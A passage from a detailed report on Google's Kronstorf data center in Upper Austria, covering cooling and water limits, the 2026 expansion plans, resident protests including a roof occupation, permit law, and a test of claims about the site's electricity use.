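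BIRK objected to holding the hearing before the tests were complete. The initiative fears that if the wells don't supply enough water, Google will switch to dry cooling, which BIRK expects to be much louder.

In dry cooling, fans blow air across closed pipes carrying the warm water, as in a car radiator. This uses almost no water, but it can't cool below the temperature of the air, and it needs far more air to remove the same amount of heat. On a summer day, it could not produce water at 21.1 °C without large chillers. More fans and compressors usually mean more noise and a higher electricity bill, so BIRK's concern is technically sound, though how much louder the plant would be depends on the equipment.

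The approved design for the first computer hall does not include dry cooling. The district authority assessed the noise of a plant with twelve evaporative towers, and its findings would not apply to a different system. Switching to dry cooling would very probably require a new noise assessment and a change to the trade permit, which would give neighbours another chance to object.

Even if the wells perform as planned, the expansion could raise the question again. Removing 500 megawatts of heat by evaporation alone would take nearly 18,000 cubic metres of water a day, not counting water drained from the towers. That is more than the permit allows the company to pump. If the towers drained the same share of water as under the current limits, the permitted withdrawal would be enough to remove about 265 megawatts by evaporation.

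Those figures assume full load and warm weather, so actual demand will be lower for much of the year. But if the enlarged site runs near 500 megawatts in a hot summer, Google will have to cool part of it another way, reduce the load or apply for more water. A much larger withdrawal could require an EIA, since the threshold for groundwater is 10 million cubic metres a year. The site would need about 10.5 million if it ran at 500 megawatts all year and the same share of water was drained off.

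## Construction, expansion plans and local opposition, April to August 2026

In April 2026, Google presented Kronstorf as the site of one data center. By the end of July it had applied to build two more halls there, and residents were organising against the project.

### The groundbreaking and its promises

Groundwork had begun by August 2025, according to *Google Starts Work on New Data Center in Austria* (Oladimeji, 2026). This was well before the district authority granted the trade permit in December and months before the ceremony on 23 April. Oladimeji puts the first phase at 42,000 square metres, including 29,000 for the data center itself. The smaller figure matches the outline of the main building in the trade permit.

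Google said that Search, YouTube, Maps, its office software Workspace and its AI capabilities depend on data centers like this one. Its written announcement gives no figure for electricity. Kurier's *Wirbel um Mega-Rechenzentrum von Google in Oberösterreich* (2026) reports that a maximum of 150 megawatts was mentioned at the ceremony.

The company promised 100 direct jobs, or two per hectare of land, and was already advertising for facility technicians, mechanical engineers and program managers. It also promised thousands more "through construction, suppliers, and local businesses", but did not say how long these would last.

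Part of that second promise had come true by October, when Tips' *Über 80 Firmen aus Oberösterreich bauen Googles Standort in Kronstorf* reported about 800 people working on the site. According to Google, more than 220 Austrian companies were involved, over 80 of them from Upper Austria. One of the largest contractors, the Zaunergroup from Wallern, called the project the biggest order in its history. The project brings business to builders in the region, but most of that work will end when construction is finished.

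Google also announced a fund for AI training with the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria. The two partners want to develop a curriculum and certificates for students over several years. The announcement does not include the size of the fund or the number of places. The company is also setting up an information center in Kronstorf where residents can learn about the site and discuss it.

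Governor Thomas Stelzer welcomed the decision as proof that Upper Austria is internationally sought-after, competitive and reliable. Land Oberösterreich (2026) also printed this statement in the state's official gazette. He expected jobs, better digital infrastructure and momentum for the state's AI strategy, and said Upper Austria wanted to develop future technologies as well as use them. The data center alone does little to help the state develop technologies, since the advertised jobs mostly involve running the facility. The training fund might do more, depending on its size.

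Achleitner, the economy minister, saw the investment as vindicating the policy of securing large commercial sites early. In Kronstorf, that policy goes back to the 2007 zoning.

### The leak in July

On the evening of 9 July, the newspaper Kronen Zeitung published Loy's report under the label "plans leaked". The report described a project worth billions that would put Kronstorf alongside Dublin, London and Zurich. As the label suggests, neither Google nor the state had announced the plans.

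A day later, Kurier reported, citing other media, that applications for further stages were already with the municipality and the district authority, and that the new plans took up the entire 50 hectares. Google would not comment on the applications. It told the news agency APA that a possible full build-out would have a maximum capacity of 500 megawatts, but would not give the yearly electricity consumption, the number of jobs or the investment. The company said its infrastructure had to grow because demand for its services was rising. It had no timetable for further news.

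The first reports differed on how much bigger the site would become. Kurier wrote that it could be two and a half times as large as planned, although going from 150 to 500 megawatts more than triples the capacity. Kurier put the yearly consumption at 1.5 to 2 terawatt-hours. On 28 July, the grid company Netz Oberösterreich put it at up to 4.4 terawatt-hours. The higher figure corresponds to running at full power all year, and the lower estimate to averaging less than half of that. The published estimate more than doubled within three weeks, while the plans stayed the same.

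In spring, around the time of the groundbreaking, a Kurier headline compared the data center's electricity use with that of 100,000 households. At 3,500 kilowatt-hours per household, that is 0.35 terawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of the figure Netz Oberösterreich gave in July.

Stelzer and Achleitner knew about the expansion before the public did. According to News.at, Achleitner said on 28 July that Google had "surprisingly" told them four weeks earlier that it would apply for the expansion straight away. That puts the conversation around the end of June, more than a week before the leak.

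Stefan Kaineder of the Greens was less well informed, although he sits in the same state government. After the leak, he said that the authority that issues EIA rulings, which is part of his department, had no official information about the enlarged project. In Upper Austria, parties receive seats in the government according to their strength, so critics and supporters of a project can serve in the same government.

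Only the timing of the expansion can have surprised the state, since anyone who had studied the 2020 EIA ruling or the water permit could have expected one. Google's April announcement, which reached far more people, did not mention an expansion.

### The applications

On 28 July, Achleitner confirmed that the applications had been submitted. The application to the municipality concerns building law, and the one to the district authority concerns the trade permit. He called the enlarged site the largest single project in the history of Upper Austria and expected an investment of several billion euros.

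Achleitner estimated that Google could have all its permits in the second half of 2027 and then start building. On the same day, Stadler (2026) reported in *Entscheidung zu Google-Vollausbau fällt erst 2027* that the decision on the full build-out would come in the first half of 2027. Both dates can be right if one authority decides before the other.

In MeinBezirk's *Protestkundgebung* (2026), published four days before the confirmation, Achleitner assured critics that every stage would have to go through a comprehensive permit procedure. This overstated how much remained to be reviewed. By his own account on 28 July, the water permit already covered the whole project, and the state had already established that the entire campus needed no EIA. Only building law and trade law remained to be addressed, so nobody could use the new applications to reopen the question of the wells.

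The building application went to a municipality whose leadership had long backed the project. Mayor Christian Kolarik, the authority responsible for the building permit, had promoted the site and also heads the association through which Kronstorf and neighbouring Hargelsberg jointly attract businesses. At the groundbreaking, he said that all decisions on the site had been unanimous. In July, he told MeinBezirk that every council decision in two decades had been unanimous apart from two abstentions. By either account, no councillor had voted against the project, so residents who opposed it had no established ally on the council.

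Andreas Auinger, a professor of business informatics and dean in Steyr, also supported the campus. He told APA that it was a historic chance for an AI cluster in Upper Austria and would strengthen data sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data. His university is Google's partner in the training fund, so he has a stake in the project.

The argument about sovereignty is also weaker than it sounds, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data from American companies such as Google even when the servers are abroad. Storing data in Austria can still help a customer meet rules on where the data must be kept.

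### How residents organised

At the trade permit hearing in November 2025, the objections came mainly from individual neighbours worried about a well, their fields or their trees. After the groundbreaking, the criticism became public. In mid-June, Tips' *Kritik an Google-Projekt in Kronstorf wird laut* reported on a rally where opponents warned of severe consequences for electricity, water and soil and called for an immediate rethink. This was more than three weeks before the leak, so the resistance began when only the first phase had been publicly announced.

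The residents' initiative BIRK (*Bürger:inneninitiative Rechenzentrum Kronstorf*, or "citizens' initiative Kronstorf data center") was active by 10 July, when Kurier reported its call for a rally at the construction site. It demanded the disclosure of contracts, an overall examination of the project, and protection from noise and the effects of waste heat.

The rally took place on 17 July. MeinBezirk put the turnout at about 200, while Stadler (2026), in *Google kassiert Profit, Kronstorf die Folgen*, counted just under 100. Neither figure shows how many participants lived in Kronstorf. They chanted that their soil and water were being stolen, adapting a slogan from the Fridays for Future climate protests, in which young people accuse politicians of stealing their future.

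BIRK stressed that it was not against digitalisation as such. It objected to the expected use of electricity and water and the loss of good farmland. It wanted stricter laws, more say for residents and a duty to use the waste heat. Google had promised to give the heat away once it found someone to take it, but had not committed to finding anyone.

Thomas Fink, speaking for the initiative at the rally, went further and called for a moratorium on new data centers. He also said that a considerable part of the additional computing power would serve military and surveillance purposes, a claim the activists on the roof repeated six weeks later.

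In response, Alfons Haber, a board member of the energy regulator E-Control, said that Upper Austria had the grid connections for up to 500 megawatts. Achleitner pointed to Austria's plans to add 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity by 2030 and to 64 wind turbines going through permit procedures in the state.

In response to concerns about water, Google cited the official experts in the water permit procedure, who had called the effects on the Enns "negligible". Google also said the plant would stay below the permitted limit in normal operation. MeinBezirk printed the reply with a figure of 5.8 million litres a day. That figure matches the daily limit for water returned to the river, so residents who took it for the plant's total water use would have underestimated the permitted withdrawal from the wells, which is 15.2 million litres a day.

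### Stricter conditions or no data center

Most of the politicians and organisations that criticised the project in July did not call for it to be stopped. Kaineder objected to building on some of the most fertile farmland and considered it a problem that the EIA Act does not cover data centers. He wanted the environmental effects to be examined very closely and the public to be informed transparently. Martin Winkler, a state minister from the Social Democrats (SPÖ), called the project a great economic opportunity, as long as it did not endanger the electricity supply of households and existing businesses.

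Environmental organisations criticised the project more sharply. WWF's soil protection spokesman, Simon Pories, described the data center as one of the state's biggest consumers of land and energy, but he asked for strict environmental conditions. Greenpeace called it a frontal attack on climate targets and security of supply. This suggests that Greenpeace opposes building it at anything near the planned size, though Kurier reported no explicit demand for a ban.

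GLOBAL 2000 focused on the law and wanted data centers to have their own entry in the EIA Act. A legal study by ÖKOBÜRO supports this demand and was online by 24 July, when the investigative podcast Die Dunkelkammer linked to it in *Google, ein Rechenzentrum* (2026). An assessment would have provided the single procedure that many critics wanted, though the authority could still have approved the project.

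BIRK's petition also called for an end to separate permits and for a transparent examination of all the risks together. It had nearly 58,000 signatures by early September, according to APA-OTS's *Demo gegen KI-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf* (2026). This is more than sixteen times Kronstorf's population, so most of the support came from elsewhere.

Fink's moratorium on new data centers could stop the two additional halls, but it would not necessarily affect the one under construction, and it could later end. It was also meant to apply beyond Kronstorf. A motion in the Lower Austrian parliament (NÖ Landtag) cites media reports that the grid operator Austrian Power Grid has received inquiries for about 2,500 megawatts for data centers alone. The capacity of the enlarged Kronstorf site would equal a fifth of that.

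Rechenzentren Nein Danke, the group that occupied the roof, opposed any data center in Kronstorf. In the interview *Rechenzentren rechnen sich nicht*, the group's spokesman, Eisler (2026), explained its demand for an immediate halt to construction there and at other planned sites. The group shared some concerns with BIRK, including the call to disclose the contracts. But BIRK's main demands would still allow a data center that passed a thorough examination, whereas a permanent halt would leave Kronstorf with an unfinished building.

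Austria has stopped a large plant this late before. In a 1978 national referendum, a narrow majority voted against starting up the finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never went into operation. The group's name echoes the anti-nuclear slogan "Nuclear power? No thanks", and WOZ's *Umweltbewegung in Österreich* (2026) reports that the resistance to data centers is reviving memories of that struggle. However, nobody had scheduled a national referendum on data centers.

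### What had changed by the end of August

In April, people living near the site could expect construction to be largely over in 2027, when Google planned to open the first phase. By August, they had to expect a second round of building to start about when the first ended. If the two new halls take as long as the first, from groundwork to opening, the work will last until about 2029.

They also no longer knew how loud the finished site would be, because the noise figures in the trade permit applied to only one hall. Two more halls would need their own cooling equipment, and the authority had yet to rule on the combined effect. Google had not promised any additional jobs in return.

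The first phase already had its permits in spring, but opponents could still influence the expansion because two authorities had yet to decide on the new applications. The activists climbed onto the roof on 30 August, less than five weeks after Achleitner confirmed the applications. By his estimate, construction of the additional halls was still at least ten months away.

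## The roof protest of 30 August 2026

The activists said they had been on the roof since 8:20 that Sunday morning. Supporters rallied outside the construction site at the same time. Press reports and photographs document the first hours fairly well, but no known report describes how the occupation ended.

### The morning at the site

The starting time comes from the activists' own press statement, which Attac Österreich published the same day. At 9:28, Linz News posted a short summary, *Protest* (2026), with the same time and much of the same wording. The statement was therefore circulating about an hour after the occupation began, but the summary does not independently confirm when the activists reached the roof.

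There is better evidence that the activists were on the roof. A report by the news agency APA, which News.at published at 10:23, referred to photographs of people on the building with a banner and smoke flares. The banner read "Rechenzentrum? Nein, danke!" ("Data center? No, thanks!") in capital letters. The activists also called for an immediate halt to construction ("Baustopp jetzt").

The site is about two kilometres from the centre of Kronstorf, between fields and two main roads, so few people other than passing drivers could have seen the banner in person. The occupation took place on a Sunday, when Austrian law keeps most workplaces closed, so it probably delayed construction little, if at all. But Eisler, the group's spokesman, who was at the rally outside, said at least one vehicle entered the site that day.

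APA counted about 15 people on the building. Tips' *Protestaktion gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf* reports about 20 "on or in front of" the site, as part of a registered rally. Both figures could be right if about 15 people were on the roof and about five stood outside, which would make the solidarity rally very small. But both figures are rounded, and the Tips figure does not separate the two groups. Eisler used the term "registered rally" only for the gathering in front of the site.

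By either count, the protest was much smaller than the rally of 17 July. The difference is weak evidence of how much support the cause had, because occupying a roof takes only a few people and exposes them to more risk than attending a rally does.

### What is missing from the reports

APA's report mentions neither a police operation nor a reaction from Google. It was last updated at 11:41, less than three and a half hours after the stated start, so it could not cover later events. The occupation was over by 7 September, when the left-wing online magazine mosaik published its interview with Eisler and referred to the occupation as an event of the previous week.

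It is not publicly known whether the activists came down on their own or the police removed them, whether Google filed a complaint, or whether anyone faced charges. Mass arrests or a stand-off of several days would probably have made the news, but a quiet ending with a few identity checks might not have.

The rally was registered, but this did not settle the legal position of the people on the roof, because registering an assembly in Austria gives participants no right to enter a private construction site. Organisers notify the authorities of an assembly and do not need their permission. The authorities can order occupiers to leave if the owner asks for help and the occupation seriously interferes with the owner's rights.

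Criminal liability is less obvious, because the Austrian offence of trespass requires force or the threat of force. People who climb onto a roof peacefully do not automatically commit it. The owner can still bring a civil suit against them for disturbing its possession, within 30 days of learning what happened and who did it. The press could easily have missed a suit by Volo zwei.

### The four demands

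The group addressed four demands to the state government of Upper Austria and the federal government:

- an immediate halt to construction in Kronstorf and to all planned data centers in Austria
- disclosure of the building plans and the intended use of data centers
- no training of military or surveillance technology in Austrian data centers
- no technology for genocide, occupation and apartheid

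The statement justifies the halt mainly on climate grounds. An unnamed spokeswoman pointed to summers of drought and record temperatures, hundreds of heat deaths, and billions in damage to farming. She argued that at such a time Austria could not sustain the "ludicrous" energy and land consumption of hyperscale data centers. The quote in Linz News also mentions water, while Attac's version does not, so the activists may have sent out more than one text.

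The demand for disclosure covered both the buildings and the expansion. The district office had already opened a file to the public that contained much of the material on the buildings. The trade permit from the Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land lists the plans by number and date and gives the size of even the small entrance building to the centimetre. The activists had more reason to complain about the expansion, because most of what the public knew about it in August came from a leak and a few official statements.

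The intended use is harder to find out. Google had described it only in general terms, and trade law did not require the company to tell the authority whose data it would process or which models it would train.

A heading on Attac's website also lists the disclosure of "contracts", which the activists' own four points do not mention. If the heading refers to agreements between Google and public bodies, anyone in Austria could request them under a right to information from public authorities that has applied since September 2025, although the authorities may withhold trade secrets. That right does not apply to a private American company, so it would usually not cover contracts between Google and its military customers.

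The demand about military and surveillance technology applies to all Austrian data centers, so it would still matter if the government stopped every new project. As worded, it covers only training, so Google could train a model abroad and run it in Kronstorf for a military customer without violating the demand. The activists evidently wanted more, since they also said they rejected any use of AI for surveillance or military purposes, in Kronstorf or elsewhere.

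The mayor and the district authority could not enforce such a ban through a permit, because their procedures do not cover what the computers are used for. Parliament would need to pass a law that defines military and surveillance technology. Inspectors would then need a way to check what the machines are running, and the group did not propose one. Such checks are difficult because civilian and military customers use the same chips and often the same models.

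The final demand is aimed at Google's business worldwide, especially Project Nimbus, through which the company provides cloud services to the Israeli government. The statement accuses Google of complicity in human rights violations, war crimes and apartheid, and also mentions its contracts with the Pentagon. Neither Nimbus nor the Pentagon contracts establish what the computers in Kronstorf will be used for, and the evidence on that question needs to be examined separately.

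### Attac's own position

Attac declared its solidarity with the activists, distributed their statement and added its own comment. Nothing published about the day indicates that Attac planned the occupation or that its staff were on the roof. Readers of the press coverage could easily confuse Attac with the activists, because APA took the activists' demands from an Attac press release.

David Walch, speaking for Attac, said that rapid technological development must not lead to more digital surveillance, polarisation, speculation and resource consumption. He concluded that digital infrastructure should be a common good under democratic control, and that the Kronstorf project therefore had to be stopped too.

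The activists objected above all to the plant's size and its military uses, while Walch was mainly concerned with who controls it. A publicly owned data center of the same size could satisfy him, though it would use as much land and electricity. The Austrian state already owns computing infrastructure on a smaller scale through the Bundesrechenzentrum, which runs IT systems for the federal administration.

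Walch did not explain what democratic control would mean for a company like Google. It could mean public ownership, a regulator with access to the site, or just a vote on whether to build. Only some of these require a halt to construction. His argument supports a halt more clearly if he doubts that the public could gain any control once Google has finished building, but he did not say this in his comment.

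### Why the group chose a roof

In the mosaik interview, Eisler said the protest's main purpose was to keep the media interested. Newspapers had covered the protests against the data center heavily during the summer, but the coverage had since faded, although local initiatives were still active. He also wanted to show that people could still do something about Kronstorf and other projects of its size.

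He then drew a lesson from Letzte Generation ("Last Generation"), a climate group whose members glued themselves to roads and whose Austrian branch gave up its protests in 2024. In his view, the hot summer of 2026 had proved the group's demands right, but the group had also shown that a few activists usually cannot prevent something big on their own. He argued that a broad movement was necessary and that, as more people joined the resistance, each would face lighter penalties and the political pressure would increase.

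This is an odd thing for a group to say just after sending about 15 people onto a roof, unless it meant the occupation as publicity to bring in more people and didn't expect to stop the builders. The choice of a Sunday fits that reading, as do the banner and smoke flares, which are more useful for photographs than for a blockade.

The protest worked as publicity, at least briefly. A national news agency reported on it within about two hours and included the group's main demands. It is much harder to tell whether the protest brought in more people. BIRK's next demonstration took place in Linz on 11 September, as announced in Tips' *Demonstration gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Linz*, but the residents' initiative had organised large protests before the occupation and did not need the roof group to do so again.

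Eisler bases his hope for a broad movement on his claim that the general public gains nothing from data centers and that most people know this. The claim is too sweeping, because many people who oppose the Kronstorf site use Google's search engine or maps every day, and those services run in data centers. It would be more defensible to say that the public gains little from this particular expansion relative to its drawbacks. To judge that, people would need to know how Google plans to use the additional capacity, which is one of the things the group wanted disclosed.

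### The exemption for ordinary data centers

The written demand for a halt applies to all planned data centers in Austria, but Eisler narrowed it in the interview. He said the group opposed the global trend towards very large hyperscale and AI data centers, of which Kronstorf was an example. It did not oppose data centers that companies based in Austria need for computing and data distribution that must take place in the country. Such centers, he said, had existed for decades.

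He supported this by saying that the number of hyperscale data centers worldwide had grown from about 400 in 2018 to 1,300 at the end of 2025. He attributed the growth to AI and to cloud technology used for AI, and said that war and surveillance were the primary cause. The figures alone cannot support the claim about war and surveillance, because they do not show what customers use the data centers for.

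The exemption makes the position more practical, since hospitals, banks and public offices all depend on data centers. But Eisler gave no size limit or other test for deciding which data centers would be exempt. Austrian companies also rent computing power from large cloud providers, so a hyperscale site can do some of the work he wanted to exempt. A limit in megawatts would be easy to apply but would not address military use. A rule based on use could cover it but would be harder to enforce, because officials can measure a grid connection far more easily than they can check what a program is for.

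### Residents and BIRK

Eisler said that almost everyone who passed the site, on foot or by bicycle, motorcycle or car, applauded, waved, honked or gave a thumbs up. Some stopped to talk about their different worries, which included energy, the loss of soil, groundwater and noise. The two exceptions he mentioned were a person who made a rude gesture from a car and a driver who sped past to cover the protesters in dust before turning into the construction site. Eisler assumed that both probably worked there.

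His account is plausible, given the earlier protests in the village, but it is weak evidence of what residents think. He was speaking for the group, and people who disagreed could have driven past without reacting. Some of those who honked may not have lived in Kronstorf, since the B309, a main road to Steyr, runs along the western edge of the site and another regional road borders it to the south-west.

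As far as Eisler knew, nobody from BIRK took part in the action. He said his group supported BIRK's work and that he had heard its members "didn't think our action was stupid", which falls short of an endorsement. BIRK had reasons to keep some distance, as its petition asked for a thorough examination of the project and it was trying to win over people who might have disliked an unauthorised occupation or the demands about Israel and the Pentagon. The two groups could still help each other, Eisler's by drawing attention to the site and BIRK by taking part in official procedures.

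### The expansion or the whole site

According to the APA report on News.at, the activists specifically wanted to prevent the expansion. In their own statement, they demanded a halt for Kronstorf without limiting it to the additional halls. That demand would also stop Google from finishing and opening the first phase, which the aim reported by APA would allow.

The slogan "Baustopp jetzt" fits the group's statement better. In August 2026, workers were building only the first phase, and Google did not yet have permission to start on the other halls, so an immediate halt to the expansion alone would have stopped no work.

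APA probably chose the narrower aim because the applications for the expansion were about a month old and were the part of the project the authorities still had to decide on. The agency may also have heard this aim from an activist, but the article doesn't quote anyone saying so. Its summary of the demands mentions a halt to "all planned data centers" but omits the explicit reference to Kronstorf. Readers who knew only this report could easily have thought the group opposed the expansion but accepted the first hall.

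The group's own text is the better source for what the group wanted. APA's version is closer to what it could realistically achieve, because the law treats a project with permits very differently from one still waiting for them.

### Who could lawfully stop the first phase

By the day of the protest, the first phase had both of its main construction permits. In January, Capacity's *Google finally commits to much-anticipated Austria data centre* (2026) quoted Mayor Christian Kolarik as saying that the building law procedure was complete and the project approved. The trade permit dated from December 2025. Parties to the trade procedure had four weeks after the permit was delivered to challenge it in the administrative court, for a fee of 50 euros, and no challenge is known. An appeal would not necessarily have prevented construction from starting, since trade law generally allows a company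 to build before its permit is final if it follows the permit's conditions.

Once permits are final, an authority needs a specific legal reason to interfere with them. The main possibilities were these:

| Who could act | Legal reason | Situation in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Kronstorf | The work departs from the building permit | No known breach |
| District authority | The company breaches the trade permit, or the work endangers life, health or property | No known breach or danger of this kind |
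| State government | The project needed an EIA and did not have one | The same government had ruled in 2020 that it needed none |
| Federal parliament | A new law stops the project | Likely to lead to claims for compensation |

A breach would usually lead to a temporary halt. The district authority would first order the company to correct the problem and could close the site if it did not comply. The trade act requires a permit before anyone builds a plant that needs one, and the early groundwork may have breached this rule because it began months before the company had its trade permit. Whether moving earth counts as building depends on what the workers did and on any other permits they had. The company had the trade permit by August 2026, so the earlier work could at most have led to a fine.

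The state government's strongest power comes from the EIA Act. If an authority grants a permit for a project that should have had an assessment, the state government can declare the permit void within three years, which would stop the project until an EIA was complete. But to do this in Kronstorf, the government would have had to get around its own final ruling from 2020, for example by showing that Google was building something substantially different from what it had described. Criticism of the government's reasoning about diesel engines is not enough by itself to undo a final decision.

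Under general administrative law, an authority can also reopen a case if the applicant obtained the permit by deception, or if important evidence that already existed comes to light later. It can change a final decision when this is unavoidable to protect life or health or to prevent severe damage to the economy, but it must interfere as little as possible with existing rights. The economic exception is meant for emergencies, so it would probably not help people who fear higher electricity prices. A data center that had not yet opened could hardly have caused severe economic damage by August.

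The state and federal governments have some influence over the district authority. Because trade law is federal, the responsible minister can instruct the authority through the governor. But an instruction cannot create a legal reason that does not exist, and Volo zwei could have challenged an unlawful halt in court. Building permits are the municipality's own responsibility, and neither government can tell the mayor how to decide on them.

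The trade permit lapses if the plant does not start operating within five years, and the authority can extend this period to seven years on request. Opponents would have had to keep the whole plant from opening until at least the end of 2030 for the permit to lapse through delay alone.

### The scope for refusing the expansion

The two additional halls had no building or trade permit yet, so the authorities could still refuse them, but not simply because many people were opposed. The district authority has to apply the same test as for the first phase, which covers neighbours, road traffic, and nearby schools, churches and hospitals. If conditions can solve a problem, the authority must impose them and grant the permit.

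That test excludes most of the reasons the activists gave on 30 August, including electricity consumption, the loss of farmland and military uses of AI. The combined noise of three halls is a much better ground for refusal. A finding of unacceptable noise could force Google to build more screens, use quieter machines or reduce the project, and could lead to refusal if nothing else worked.

Opponents who wanted to stop the project because of its energy use or its purpose needed a change in the law. Parliament could still act before Google received permits for the expansion. Stopping the first phase would be more expensive because Google was already building under valid permits.

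Austria took such a loss after the 1978 referendum on Zwentendorf, when parliament banned nuclear power stations and the finished plant became worthless as a power station. Its owners were mostly public utilities, so much of the loss stayed within the public sector. In Kronstorf, a private foreign company could demand its money back.

An occupation has also helped to stop a large Austrian project that already had its permits. In December 1984, several thousand people occupied the wetlands near Hainburg, east of Vienna, where workers were about to clear the forest for a hydropower station. After a violent police operation, the federal government suspended the clearing over Christmas. The occupation delayed the work while opponents with legal standing challenged the water permit in court. In January 1985, the Administrative Court barred further work while it considered their complaint, and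 it overturned the permit in 1986.

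## Testing the protesters' claims on electricity and land

The activists objected to the site's use of electricity and farmland and warned of rising electricity prices. Austria Compass' *Aktivisták foglalták el a Google építési területét* (2026) also reports the claim that the 50-hectare site would use more electricity than all the households in Upper Austria.

### From megawatts to a yearly total

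Running at full load all year, the first phase would use 1.31 terawatt-hours and the enlarged site 4.38.

Actual use will be lower, because an operator plans for peak demand, such as a hot afternoon with every computer busy, and needs less the rest of the time. Some machines are always idle or awaiting repair, and a new hall takes time to fill.

The legal study for ÖKOBÜRO, Schamschula (2026), *Einführung von Schwellenwerten für Datencenter im Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfungsgesetz (UVP-G)*, gives a lower figure for the enlarged site, up to 3.5 terawatt-hours a year. Schamschula relies on press reports that Austrian Power Grid (APG), which runs the country's high-voltage network, had promised Google about 400 of the 800 megawatts it requested. Running at 400 megawatts all year gives 3.5 terawatt-hours, so his figure also assumes full load, but with a smaller connection. Measured against Google's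 500 megawatts, it implies an average load of 80 per cent. For the first phase he estimates 0.9 to 1.3 terawatt-hours, and the lower end implies a load of just under 70 per cent.

Google's figure of 500 megawatts is for the full build-out, including the first phase, but some later reports are less clear. News.at gives 150 megawatts for the first stage and up to 500 for the second, which a reader could mistakenly add up to 650.

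The size of the halls supports the lower total. The two new ones would measure 290 by 100 metres and 170 by 100 metres, or 46,000 square metres together, compared with about 29,000 for the first. They would draw about one and a half times as much power per square metre as the first hall if they shared the remaining 350 megawatts, and more than twice as much if they alone used 500 megawatts.

At the first hall's power density, all three halls would draw just under 390 megawatts, so even a total of 500 megawatts would require denser equipment. Denser equipment is technically plausible, as the Austrian parliament's briefing *KI-Rechenzentren* puts the power density of AI data centers at up to 30 times that of conventional ones.

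### The comparison with households

Upper Austria's households used 3.70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and the whole state used 13.86, according to the official energy report, *Oberösterreichischer Energiebericht* (Dell, 2025). The table compares the site with both totals.

| Assumption | Average power | Use per year | Compared with all households | Compared with the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
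| First phase, Schamschula's lower estimate | 103 MW | 0.90 TWh | 24% | 6.5% |
| First phase, full load | 150 MW | 1.31 TWh | 36% | 9.5% |
| Enlarged site, Schamschula's estimate | 400 MW | 3.50 TWh | 95% | 25% |
| Enlarged site, full load | 500 MW | 4.38 TWh | 118% | 32% |

The claim is false by a wide margin for the first phase. It could become true for the enlarged site only if the average draw exceeded 422 megawatts, or 84 per cent of the maximum. That would be high for a data center, although long training runs keep machines busier than users' requests do.

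Schamschula writes that the enlarged site would use more electricity than all the state's households, but his figure of 3.5 terawatt-hours for the site is slightly below the official household total. He puts household use at only about 2.5 terawatt-hours, a number he takes from press reports. That is too low, because the state's households already used 2.62 terawatt-hours in 2005 and their consumption has risen by 41 per cent since then.

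The two household totals probably differ because the official one includes homes with electric heating or heat pumps. Upper Austria has roughly 660,000 households, so the official total works out at about 5,600 kilowatt-hours each. The common comparison with 375,000 households is based on 3,500 kilowatt-hours each, which is typical of a home that uses electricity for lighting and appliances. At the higher average, the first phase at full load would use as much electricity as about 235,000 households, 140,000 fewer than the press reported.

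### Demand and supply in the state

At full load, the enlarged site would use 60 per cent as much electricity as all of Upper Austria's industry and manufacturing used in 2023, which was 7.32 terawatt-hours. It would also use about 6 per cent of Austria's electricity, which Oesterreichs Energie's *Stromstatistik 2026* (2026) puts at 71.5 terawatt-hours for 2025.

The increase would also be sudden. Electricity use in Upper Austria has stayed close to 14 terawatt-hours for about ten years. In 2024, Upper Austria was the only Austrian state where consumption did not rise, according to the energy regulator E-Control's *Statistikbroschüre 2025* (2025).

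Power stations in the state generated about 16.7 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *Energie Telegramm Nr. 72*, a newsletter of the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKO). On paper, that would cover present demand and the data center's first phase, a total of about 15.2 terawatt-hours. If the enlarged site ran at full load, demand would be about 18.2 terawatt-hours, and the state would need more power stations or more imports.

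Yearly totals hide how much harder it is to meet a data center's demand in winter. Rivers carry less water then and solar panels produce little, while the data center keeps drawing roughly the same power. Speaking about Austrian energy planning in general, Stefan Pestl of the gas storage company RAG told Steininger and Groll (2026), in *Woher der Strom in Zukunft kommen soll*, that planning by yearly totals leads to cheap sales in summer and expensive purchases in winter.

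Wind power would help because it produces more in winter, but Upper Austria's wind turbines generated only 113 gigawatt-hours in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the state's electricity. The 64 turbines that Achleitner mentioned in July might add 0.8 to 0.9 terawatt-hours a year if each generates 12 to 14 gigawatt-hours, a reasonable assumption for a modern turbine. That would not be enough to supply the first phase at full load.

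The site would also greatly increase the Austrian data center industry's electricity use. According to Martin Madlo, president of the industry's association, the roughly 50 existing centers have 100 megawatts of connected power and use 1.4 terawatt-hours a year (Kotrba, 2026, *Wie viel Strom so ein Rechenzentrum frisst und woher er kommt*). These figures cannot both be right, because 100 megawatts can deliver at most 0.88 terawatt-hours in a year. At full load, the enlarged site would roughly quadruple the industry's electricity use if the consumption figure is correct, or multiply it by at least six if the connected power figure is correct.

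### How a large consumer affects electricity bills

An electricity bill in Austria has three main parts: the energy itself, grid fees, and taxes and levies. A new data center can affect the energy charge and the grid fees in different ways.

The price of the energy follows the wholesale market. The cheapest power stations run first, and the most expensive one still needed sets the price for all of them. When a large consumer adds steady demand, a more expensive station sometimes has to run, often one that burns gas. The price then rises for every buyer, including those far from the data center.

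The enlarged site would add at most 500 megawatts to a national peak of around 10,000. Because Austria trades electricity with its neighbours, producers abroad would meet part of the demand and limit the effect on prices, except when the cross-border lines are full. For a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, each extra euro per megawatt-hour on the wholesale price would cost 3.50 euros a year before tax. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Kronstorf would raise the wholesale price.

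A large new customer can raise or lower grid fees. Suppose a grid costs 100 million euros a year and its customers use 10 terawatt-hours, so the fee is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A new customer then uses another 4 terawatt-hours and pays the same fee as everyone else. If the grid needs no expansion, the fee can fall to about 0.7 cents. If the new customer makes the operator spend another 60 million euros a year, the fee rises to 1.14 cents.

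Real fees are more complicated, because customers connected directly to high-voltage lines do not pay for the local grid they bypass. But the principle is the same, and Google's planned data center in Bissen, Luxembourg, is an example of the favourable case. It could reduce grid costs there although it would use as much electricity as all the country's households, according to Tageblatt's *Google-Datenzentrum verbraucht so viel wie alle Luxemburger Haushalte* (2026). The activists in Upper Austria make almost the same comparison with household use, but readers can infer little from it about who will pay more.

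### The grid connection in Kronstorf

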